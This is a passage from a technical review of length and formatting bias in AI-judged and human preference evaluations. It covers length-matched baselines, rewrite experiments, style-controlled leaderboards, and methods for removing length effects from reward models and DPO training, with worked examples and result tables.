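Researchers can avoid the regression by comparing answers of similar length. Zhengyu Hu and colleagues do this with AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval introduced in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, answer all 805 instructions five times, once in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares each test answer with the baseline answer from the same band.

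Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Conditional entropy is only a rough substitute for completeness, because text can be unpredictable without being useful.

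To test the division, the researchers changed one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times adds length but no information, and the tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did much worse than the originals, although the researchers kept entropy about the same. More detailed answers, with higher entropy, won more often. So the judge did not reward all added length, though a repeated answer is crude padding and easy to spot.

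The team also asked 25 people who work on language models in the technology industry to compare answers. Three chatbots had each answered under three prompts: a concise one, a detailed one, and an "enhanced" one that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Answers | AI judge, raw | AI judge, length-controlled | People, standard baseline | People, length-matched baseline |
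|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1 | 25.7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8 | 38.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 56.5 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 13.2 | 31.0 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 42.7 | 38.5 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
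| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 48.9 | 40.6 | 46.6 | 43.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because the controlled rates are far from the human votes against the standard baseline. This comparison is unfair because those voters saw answers of unequal length and could reward length, which the controlled rate leaves out. Their votes against the length-matched baseline are a better comparison.

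The length-controlled rate is still higher than the length-matched human rate for all three sets of concise answers, by 6 to 22 points, and lower for all six sets of longer answers, by 1 to 10 points. This pattern would follow from the completeness objection. If the length coefficient includes credit for content, the adjustment raises the rates of short answers too much and lowers those of long answers too much.

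The bands are 200 words wide, however, so a very short answer could still be compared with a much longer one. Baseline answers in the lowest band average 146 words, so this mismatch could explain part of the large gap for concise answers. The two methods also differ in that AdapAlpaca alters the baseline's answer, while the regression predicts the result if the test chatbot's answer were as long as the usual baseline's.

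Comparing GPT-4 Turbo's answers in the five length bands with its standard answers, which average 364 words, shows a further problem. The raw win rate rose from 20.7% in the shortest band to 71.2% at 600–800 words, then fell to 67.0% in the longest. The controlled win rate stayed between 43.8% and 54.3% in the first four bands but dropped to 36.2% in the last, where answers averaged 913 words and the regression had to extrapolate.

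AdapAlpaca also indicates how much of a gain remains when length can't contribute. DPO made the answers of three models from Tülu 2, a family of open chatbots, about 40% longer and raised the models' win rates. Against baseline answers of matching length, 53% to 67% of the gain in log-odds remained, so the judge preferred the new answers for more than their length.

### Answers with deliberate flaws

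Another approach is to deliberately damage the substance of an answer and see whether judges notice. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to 40 general questions, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, some answers were correct, some contained factual errors of increasing severity, and some imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. The researchers checked and edited the answers by hand. Pairing every kind with every other in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons.

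The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. The table shows how much each change lowers the Elo rating of a correct 100-word answer.

| Change | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
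| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

Crowd workers penalized a short answer almost twice as heavily as one with several major errors. One major error was advising ten cups of coffee a day to combat stress. The experts and both AI judges penalized major errors more than brevity, although GPT-4 rated a longer answer with several minor errors above a short, correct one. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain.

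Crowd workers agreed with the other judges hardly more often than chance, which suggests that many of them voted without reading closely. This supports using style control when the voters are members of the public. But the experiment separates length from errors, not from completeness. A 50-word answer usually contains less information than one twice as long, so the effect of halving an answer doesn't measure style alone.

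Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to shorten answers without removing content. They had GPT-4o-mini compress a strong open chatbot's Arena-Hard answers as far as possible while keeping every factual claim. They also made sarcastic and repetitive versions, and a version in which they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the chatbot's score fell by 63% for compressed answers, 96% for sarcastic ones, 8% for repetitive ones and only 13% for wrong ones.

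These percentages show that a judge can overlook a serious error while reacting strongly to tone. They don't measure the effects of style and substance in comparable units. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while the wrong version changes a single fact. Extreme compression may remove explanations that a reader needs, even when all the claims remain.

Feuer and colleagues also compared AI judges' preferences with scores on SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 benchmarks with known answers that covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. DPO training raised three chatbots' scores on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, by 4.6 to 22.8 points. The changes on SOS-Bench were small and mixed. World-knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, safety scores rose by 0.4 to 5.0, and instruction-following scores rose for some chatbots and fell for others.

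Their abstract goes further and states that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. But their comparison of eight chatbots found correlations of 0.40 to 0.68 between two preference rankings and two benchmarks with right answers. With only eight chatbots, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be distinguishable from chance, so these results can't rule out a relationship. They also don't show that style control would strengthen it. Style control did not measurably strengthen the relationship on the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed.

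### Rewriting answers twice

Rewriting offers a more direct estimate of what padding does. A researcher asks a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, then compares the two scores. But the model usually also corrects typos and tidies the prose, and these changes affect the score too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every answer twice. For a short answer, the procedure has three steps:

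1. Have the model make the answer longer.
2. Have it make the longer version short again.
3. Subtract the reward model's score for the second rewrite from its score for the first.

Both versions have now passed through the rewriter, so its usual improvements cancel out. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured the effect of the first letter, which should be zero. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, mostly because the typos were gone, and a second rewrite that restored the vowel also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, whereas comparing the first rewrite with the original would have attributed two points to the first letter.

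The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening an answer, and that they add the same amount to the reward whatever the answer's length. The first assumption is questionable for length, because a model that shortens a text may drop content that it then can't restore, and one that lengthens a text may add new information.

Reber and colleagues found that, for several leading reward models, simply comparing long and short answers gave a much larger length effect than the double rewrite did. They suggest that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This agrees with the completeness objection, but a leaderboard's coefficient is probably less inflated than their simple estimate, because a leaderboard compares answers to the same prompt and their estimate compares answers to different prompts.

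More recent AI judges may penalize padding. Soumik (2026), an independent researcher, tested five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on answers paired with expanded versions. All five tended to prefer the concise version. They weren't just choosing the shorter answer, because when he cut answers short, they identified the better one 92% to 100% of the time. A regression on such judges' verdicts could still produce a positive length coefficient if longer answers in ordinary use contain more substance.

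His result conflicts with the 63% loss that Feuer and colleagues found for compressed answers. His experiment added words to a finished answer, while theirs removed them, and the two used different judges. Neither involved human voters.

*JudgmentBench* shows how hard it is to run such an experiment with people. In its original pairs, the longer output was nearly always the better one. The researchers therefore generated new outputs with set word counts to reverse the difference in length, and 12 returning annotators judged 300 of the new pairs. Even so, *JudgmentBench* cautions that the analysis can't separate length bias from substantive quality. A model that has to write a shorter answer also has to decide what to leave out.

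### The trials that the Arena announced

As of October 2026, LMArena does not appear to have published the randomized trials that Li and colleagues planned. When it added tone to its regression in April 2025, it still described its analysis as observational.

A trial of markdown would be fairly easy to run. In each contest, the site could pick one of the two answers at random and show it as plain text, with the same words but no headers, bullets or bold type. Since the choice wouldn't depend on which chatbot wrote the answer or how good it was, the plain answer would win half the time if markdown made no difference. If markdown were worth 0.10 in log-odds, about 3,100 votes between evenly matched chatbots would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. By early 2024, the Arena had collected many times that number of votes.

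Length is harder to randomize than bold type because changing it means adding or deleting words, and voters may respond to what those words say. A trial could compare several kinds of change, such as repeating points, adding examples and omitting steps, and estimate a separate effect for each. The results would show how much of the length coefficient a leaderboard should remove, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

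## What changes when the regression is fitted to training pairs

In their paper on AlpacaEval's length correction, Dubois and colleagues write that the correction "could however be used in the RLHF setting" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They encourage others to try this but don't say how. The equation needs little change, but a leaderboard and a training run use the result differently. A leaderboard needs one number per chatbot, so its maintainers can leave the votes as they are, fit a style term and ignore it when ranking. Reward models and DPO learn from the votes themselves, so a developer who wants to remove the influence of length must decide whether to keep, weight, rewrite or drop each pair, or change the formula that training optimizes.

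A style coefficient can be used to estimate how many preference labels were decided by style, but not to identify which ones. By the Arena's 2024 estimate, when two chatbots are equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation of extra relative length wins about 56 of 100 contests. If extra length deserves no credit, about six of those wins should have gone to the shorter answer.

The adjusted ratings don't help to find them either. On the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that the plain and formatting-controlled ratings favour different chatbots in 5.3% of contests. The winning answer had more bold type, lists and headers in 51.6% of those 7,273 votes, and the losing answer had more in 40.9%. Reversing the labels of all of them would therefore overturn many votes that had already gone against formatting.

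### Why the votes no longer pin down the length coefficient

Arena votes identify the length coefficient, meaning that a large enough sample would leave only one possible value for it. They do so because a chatbot's strength is a single number, which can't vary with the text of its answers.

A reward model reads the text and can work out the length for itself. Suppose a developer trains one together with a length term:

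log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + γ · [ ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂) ]

In this model, r is the reward, x is the prompt and ℓ(y) is the length of answer y in standard deviations. For any number c, adding c · ℓ(y) to the reward of every answer and lowering γ by c leaves every prediction the same, because the difference in reward rises by c · [ ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂) ] and the length term falls by the same amount.

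A reward that ignores length, with the length coefficient γ at 0.25, fits the votes exactly as well as a reward that adds 0.25 per unit of length, with γ at zero. More votes can't distinguish the two. Which one training reaches depends on details such as the starting values and any penalty on large weights. Deleting the length term after training, as a leaderboard does, could therefore remove all of the preference for length or none of it.

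The leaderboards' nonlinear measures of length give only weak help in identifying γ. Take three answers to the same prompt, with 100, 200 and 400 tokens. The Arena's relative difference is 0.33 between the first two, 0.33 between the last two, and 0.60 between the shortest and the longest. If the measure were the difference between two answers' individual length scores, the last figure would be the sum of the other two, 0.67. A reward model scores answers one at a time, so it can't reproduce the Arena's measure exactly, and in principle the votes could identify γ from the shortfall of 0.07. But that estimate would depend on the assumed curve being almost exactly right.

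*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) describes the same difficulty outside preference learning. Gui and Veitch ask how much a polite tone affects how quickly an email gets a reply. An analyst would like to adjust for everything else in the email, but the full text also determines its tone. Adjusting for the full text violates overlap, the condition that requires both polite and rude emails at every level of the adjustment variables. Gui and Veitch note that a model given both the text and the tone could ignore the tone.

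One remedy is to adjust only for the parts of the text that matter for other reasons, such as its topic, and to discard parts that only reveal the tone. This works if an email with the same remaining content could have been either polite or rude. For length, the equivalent condition is that answers with the same useful content come in both long and short versions.

Preference data may come close to violating this condition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, because complete answers often need elaboration. They tested the effect of correlated qualities with UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for each answer's truthfulness and instruction following. They constructed a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters, labelled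 pairs with it, and trained reward models on sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees.

| Correlation in the training set | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed, but accuracy on data that broke the correlation fell by almost seven points. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback, so this situation is ordinary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to a shortage of informative examples, since the two scores were never perfectly correlated. A correlation between length and completeness could cause the same problem. A reward model that attributes the effect of completeness to length would still look accurate on held-out pairs from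 the same source.

### Fixing the coefficient in advance

Developers have to add an assumption to separate length from the rest of the reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) splits a trained reward model's score into a calibrated reward and a bias, and assumes that the bias changes only slowly with length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes that the length component is linear in length, but developers must still choose the slope. Several training losses instead penalize any correlation between reward and length.

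The simplest option is to estimate the coefficient beforehand, in a regression that doesn't take the text as input, then freeze it while the reward model trains. Researchers had already used this approach for natural language inference, where a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written many of the contradictions by adding words such as "not". On the SNLI benchmark, a classifier given only the second sentence was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% for always guessing the most common label.

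He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, train a classifier on shortcuts in the data and freeze it. They then train a second classifier so that the two together predict the labels, and use only the second after training. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) contrasts this two-step method with methods that train both classifiers at once. For preference pairs, only the two-step method fixes the size of the length term before the reward model can learn the effect of length itself.

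The Bradley–Terry formula shows what the frozen term does to a reward model. Let r₀ be the reward that ordinary training would reach and g the frozen length coefficient. The votes haven't changed, so the best fit must still predict the same log-odds. The new reward and the frozen term therefore have to add up to the old reward:

r(x, y) + g · ℓ(y) = r₀(x, y), so r(x, y) = r₀(x, y) − g · ℓ(y)

With a flexible network and plenty of data, training with a frozen term gives the same result as training an ordinary reward model and then subtracting a fixed penalty for length. Both rewards may also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in every comparison. The votes do not correct an error in g.

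In the earlier invented example, the regression gave a length coefficient of 0.25, although padding accounted for only 0.10 and completeness for the rest. A developer who freezes the coefficient at 0.25 therefore deducts 0.15 too much per unit of length. In training with β at 0.1, the excess deduction divides the optimal chatbot's odds of giving the longer of two answers one unit apart by exp(0.15 / 0.1), or about 4.5. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but the error still pushes towards answers that are too short.

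He and colleagues explicitly assume that the shortcut and the real evidence are independent once the label is known. For preference pairs, this means that among pairs won by the longer answer, the size of the length gap is unrelated to the content. That is unlikely if longer answers tend to be more complete. He and colleagues also warn that a shortcut may contain useful information, and their method reduced accuracy somewhat on the original test sets.

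Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting a fitted coefficient removes an association but doesn't isolate what length itself causes. They distinguish two forms of overcorrection. In the first, the coefficient is too large, and a smaller one fixes the problem. In the second, the feature carries real information about quality, and rescaling generally doesn't help. In the invented example, lowering g to 0.10 works because the reward model can recognize completeness in the text. A weaker reward model might detect completeness only through length, in which case any deduction for padding would also penalize completeness.

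### Balancing weights

Developers can instead leave the formula alone and change how much each pair counts. They first fit a style-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the preferred answer from the style covariates and nothing else. Each pair then gets a balancing weight:

weight = 1 / ( 2 × predicted probability of the observed label, given style )

If 100 pairs have the same difference in length and the longer answer wins 60 of them, the baseline predicts 0.6 for those wins and 0.4 for the other 40. The longer answers' wins get a weight of 0.83 and the shorter answers' wins get 1.25. Each group then counts as 50 pairs, so length no longer predicts the label.

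Unequal weights make the estimates noisier because a few pairs have more influence on the result. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If the longer answer wins a share p of the n pairs in a group, this equals 4p(1 − p)n. The table gives values for 100 pairs.

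| Wins by the longer answer | Weight of a longer win | Weight of a shorter win | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96 |
| 70 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84 |
| 80 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 64 |
| 90 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 36 |

Correcting a mild imbalance loses little of the sample. Balancing the RLCD dataset as a single group, for example, would keep 93% of the sample, even though the longer answer wins 63.1% of the time. But the baseline weights each pair by its own difference in length, which can give extreme weights to pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a different formula when they reweighted 74,508 pairs by length alone, and they left the pairs with the largest length differences at their original weight.

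Weighting training pairs targets the same reward as subtracting a style penalty. Suppose the full text of a pair supports the longer answer at odds of 3 to 1, while its style alone gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The balancing weights divide the first odds by the second, so the reward model learns odds of 2 to 1. Dividing odds is the same as subtracting log-odds, so a flexible reward model trained on weighted pairs reaches the ordinary reward minus the style term, just as it would with a frozen style term. Any error in the baseline affects both methods equally. With limited data the results can differ, because weighting changes which pairs have the most influence.

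*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses a related scheme, weighting each example by one minus the probability that a bias-only model gives to the correct label. For the 60–40 split, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, which also balance the labels, since 60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6 both equal 24. Unlike the earlier scheme, this one makes lopsided pairs count for less overall. The average weight is 0.48 in a 60–40 group but only 0.18 in a 90–10 group. No pair can get a weight above one, but the reward model learns mainly from pairs whose style barely predicts the winner.

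Balancing also removes more of the association between length and preference than a leaderboard would. A style-only baseline has no terms for chatbot strength, so its length coefficient includes the advantage of stronger chatbots that also write more. In Liu's analysis of Arena votes, most of the word-count coefficient disappeared in contests between evenly matched chatbots, but balancing weights would remove all of it.

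### Longer answers that deserve to win

An even split is the right target only if length has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs, and perfectly careful judges would have chosen it in 55. Balancing then removes ten wins when only five were excess. In log-odds, the observed preference for length is 0.41, of which quality justifies 0.20, and balancing subtracts the full 0.41. The trained reward model then undervalues longer answers by about as much as the original labels overvalued them.

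A developer who knew the figure of 55 could aim for it by weighting longer wins by 55/60 (0.92) and shorter wins by 45/40 (1.13). But the developer can't get this number from the labels. It may be higher than the observed share, as in *JudgmentBench*, where the judges picked the longer output too rarely. Balancing those labels would make the judges' main error worse.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length, since people often rate thorough explanations higher and sometimes ask for detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower goal than neutrality, which is that length should make no difference to the reward when two answers are equally correct, so that wordiness alone can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. This goal is easier to defend, but testing it requires pairs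 of answers whose correctness is known, which an ordinary preference dataset doesn't provide.

### Random errors in the labels

Balancing can also amplify random labeling errors. In another invented dataset of 100 pairs, the longer answer is truly better in 60, and judges mislabel 10% of the pairs at random.

| | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 54 | 36 |
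| Wrong labels | 4 | 6 |
| Share wrong | 7% | 14% |
| Balancing weight | 0.86 | 1.19 |

Labels that favour the shorter answer are wrong twice as often as those that favour the longer one, because their mistakes come from the larger group of pairs, in which the longer answer was better. Balancing gives these labels more weight, which here raises the weighted share of wrong labels only slightly, from 10% to 10.6%. If the longer answer were truly better in 90 of the 100 pairs, half of the 18 labels favouring the shorter answer would be wrong, and balancing would raise the weighted share of wrong labels from 10% to almost 26%.

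The result reverses if the mistakes favour longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 50 pairs and the shorter answer in another 50, but hurried judges wrongly pick the longer answer in ten. The longer answer again wins 60 times, and all ten mistakes are among those wins. Balancing now lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 8.3%.

The observed splits in the first and last examples are almost the same, 58–42 and 60–40, so a developer can't tell from a style coefficient which case applies. To find out, the developer could have careful judges relabel random samples of pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one. Detecting the difference between 7% and 14% with 80% probability would take roughly 270 pairs of each kind. Relabelling them would cost much less than training on the wrong weights.

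### Auditing a dataset before correcting it

An auditor can start with a style-only baseline, using cross-validation to measure how well differences in length and markdown predict the labels of held-out pairs. All the pairs for one prompt should be held out together, because the same answer may appear in several of them.

*Data Checklist* (2024) reports a similar test on two preference datasets, SHP and HH-helpful. Length contained usable information about the label in both, more in SHP than in HH-helpful, but the text contained information that length did not. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends accepting new datasets only if they pass such checks. In its own collection of answers written to be colder or warmer in tone, seven surface features alone sorted answers into three levels of warmth with 65.6% accuracy.

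A high score on this test means that a reward model could predict many labels without using the content. The labels may still be correct, because the longer answers may be better. A low score doesn't rule out that other style features predict the labels, because the baseline covers only the features that the auditor listed.

*Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a short list can be. In the EmoPrefer dataset, people watched a video and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the choice in 1,625 pairs without using the video or the descriptions. They scored the predictions by weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy, on which guessing scores about 50.

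| What the predictor used | Score |
|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 |
| Which AI system wrote each description | 65.5 |
| Both | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge that read the descriptions | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuned judges that also had video frames | 66.8–67.2 |

Another judge, which reasoned step by step, scored only 59.7. Length alone was a modest shortcut for predicting the choice, but knowing which system wrote each description worked nearly as well as reading them. Matching the descriptions for length would not have solved this problem, since the writer's identity alone still scored 63.6 among the 310 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%.

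The fine-tuned judges did not receive the systems' names, but each system's style is recognizable enough that a simple word-frequency classifier could identify the writer 99.5% of the time. In the 552 pairs where people had preferred the system with the worse overall record, the trained judges still chose the system with the better record in 63–80% of cases. Some systems may have earned their records by writing better descriptions, but a reward model trained on these labels could reach the same score without checking whether a description fits the video.

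The auditor should refit the baseline with model indicators wherever the dataset records which chatbot wrote each answer. If the style coefficients fall sharply, style was mostly a marker of which chatbot wrote the answer, and balancing weights would penalize the chatbots that tend to win. The remaining coefficients measure the association within each chatbot's own answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* controlled for the prompt, the chatbot and the answer's position, and still found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93. The completeness of the answers may explain part of this association.

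This step requires a record of which chatbot wrote each answer. UltraFeedback is a good candidate because it contains answers from many chatbots, but an auditor should check whether the copy in use still has that record. A version reduced to chosen and rejected texts can support only the plain baseline.

Fitting the regression separately for different tasks and conversation lengths can reveal pairs that need different corrections. In the French votes, bold type mattered less after the first turn, and its association with winning also varied by subject. One standard deviation more bold type was associated with 15.0% higher odds of winning in conversations about education and 63.7% higher odds in those about politics and government. Zilinskas and colleagues also split the votes by the chatbots' ratings. More lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds among the lowest-rated chatbots and 5.4%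 lower odds among the highest-rated. A developer who trained on answers from strong chatbots and corrected for style with one pooled coefficient might therefore penalize lists that the voters already disliked.

Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. Separate fits also can't correct for differences between the people within a group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more detailed answers. When people write their own prompts, as they do on the Arena, the people who compare long answers may be those who like them most.

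If an AI judge produced the labels, the auditor can run an experiment in which a language model lengthens a sample of answers without adding content and the original judge compares the pairs again. Mathematics suits this well because a correct solution can be made much longer and stay correct. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on correct answers stretched to an average of 477 words. The double rewriting in *RATE* also helps because it cancels the rewriter's incidental improvements.

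The change in the judge's verdicts estimates the effect of padding on that judge, which is closer to what a developer wants to subtract than any coefficient fitted to the original labels. But the estimate applies only to the kind of padding that the rewriter adds, and a developer can't repeat the test if the judge has been retired, as AlpacaEval's original judge was. For old human votes, the test would require recruiting new voters.

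The choice of coefficient can matter more than the choice of correction method. An audit might find a length coefficient of 0.40 in the style-only baseline, 0.25 with model indicators, and 0.10 from padded rewrites. With β at 0.1, deducting 0.40 per unit of length instead of 0.10 lowers the optimal chatbot's odds of giving an answer one unit longer by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that will succeed in training from one that will shift the bias to another feature or go too far, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, changing only the chatbot at the start of training, with the same reward model, correction and audit data, produces outcomes ranging from success to harm. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting chatbots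 and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers as intended, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

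## Separating style inside the reward model or the DPO loss

Developers can also leave the preference pairs unchanged and correct for style in the design of the reward model, in the DPO loss, or in the scores of a finished reward model. Votes alone aren't enough to separate a reward into style and quality, so each method needs a further constraint. That constraint determines what the method removes when longer answers really are better.

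### Testing reward models with misleading style

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a public benchmark by pairing prompts on chat, reasoning and safety with a chosen and a rejected answer, but it doesn't hold style equal between the two. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench and 90% of the time on Chat Hard, its most difficult part. A correction can therefore raise a reward model's RewardBench score just by making it favor shorter answers.

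Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test that varies style on purpose. For most of its roughly 1,300 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct answer and one with an error, so the two don't differ in which chatbot wrote them. GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: detailed with markdown, detailed in plain text, and concise. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

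- On the Easy split, the correct answer has the richer style.
- On the Normal split, both answers have the same style.
- On the Hard split, the wrong answer has the richer style.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

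Skywork's reward model, among the best of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, averaged 70.1% across the benchmark, but state-of-the-art accuracy on the Hard split was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues trained an uncorrected reward model that showed the same problem, scoring 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Compared with Normal, favourable style raised the log-odds of a correct judgment by 1.08 and unfavourable style lowered them by 1.18, about what a fixed bonus for style would do.

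The Hard split doesn't isolate style completely, because GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones. In the chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406. A reward model that scores the long answer higher may be rewarding content that the summary left out. The length gap is much smaller for code, at 503 tokens against 623.

Hard accuracy is also easy to raise by overcorrecting. A rule that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy, so a correction needs to be judged on all three splits. In Wang and colleagues' main test, Patterning, a method of reweighting training pairs, raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0.

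*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original benchmark's pairs with one correct answer and three wrong ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One of its six sections, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this section if the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones. A strong preference for some irrelevant feature would widen the gap among the right answers, though the section doesn't vary length or markdown systematically.

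Accuracy on these benchmarks only partly predicts how well a reward model will work in training. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can produce a poor chatbot if the two were built from different base models. Researchers therefore also train a chatbot with the corrected reward and evaluate its answers.

### Judging a length correction by a length-corrected score

Many of these training tests use AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. The raw win rate would penalize a method for shortening answers, because its judge favors long ones. But the length-controlled rate is based on the same assumption as the methods it evaluates, that an advantage gained through length is undeserved.

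If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, a reward model with all effect of length removed trains a chatbot to leave out useful content. The judge then prefers the baseline's fuller answers, but AlpacaEval's regression attributes some of those losses to length and raises the chatbot's score to compensate. The metric has the same flaw as the training method, so it can't reveal the problem. Hu and colleagues' comparison with human votes suggests that the length-controlled win rate favours concise answers in this way.

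The circularity is only partial, because shortening an answer doesn't automatically raise a length-controlled win rate, and a chatbot that wrote nonsense would still lose. Comparing chatbots whose answers have the same average length, or using tests with known correct answers, gives stronger evidence because neither requires estimating how much length affects preferences.

### A second network to absorb the bias

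Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, adapted the two-classifier idea from natural language inference to reward models. They train two networks on the same preference pairs. The main expert is an ordinary reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The bias expert is much smaller, with 560 million, and is meant to learn only length. The method, called a product of experts, multiplies the two outputs and fits the labels to the result. If the outputs are probabilities of winning, multiplying and rescaling them amounts to adding log-odds:

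log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ = main expert's log-odds + bias expert's log-odds

The main expert does not need to learn what the bias expert already explains. After training, the developers discard the bias expert and score the chatbot's answers with the main one.

Unlike the frozen length term, the bias expert does not receive an answer's length as a number. To keep it from learning more than length, Shen and colleagues make it small, give it a higher learning rate, and add random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words. The separation thus depends on a weak network learning length and little else.

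Their results cast doubt on that assumption. They tried versions of the method at four network sizes, and the bias expert's accuracy on held-out labels was never more than 0.9 points below the main expert's. At 7.1 billion parameters, the bias expert scored 66.7% and the main expert 67.5%. Either the bias expert had learned a good deal about quality, or the main expert had learned little beyond the simple cues that the bias expert was supposed to take over.

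The reward models' preference for length shrank but didn't disappear. Across three base models, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24, and from 0.18 to 0.14. In the clearest training test, a chatbot based on Alpaca wrote answers about 15% shorter than one trained with an ordinary reward model, but still 14% longer than its answers before reinforcement learning.

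Human judges gave the new chatbot a win rate of 57% against the conventionally trained one, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 60%. These results are more persuasive than a length-controlled rate would be, because the judges saw the answers at their natural lengths and GPT-4's known bias toward longer answers worked against the new chatbot's shorter ones. Shen and colleagues caution that the human evaluation used a small sample.

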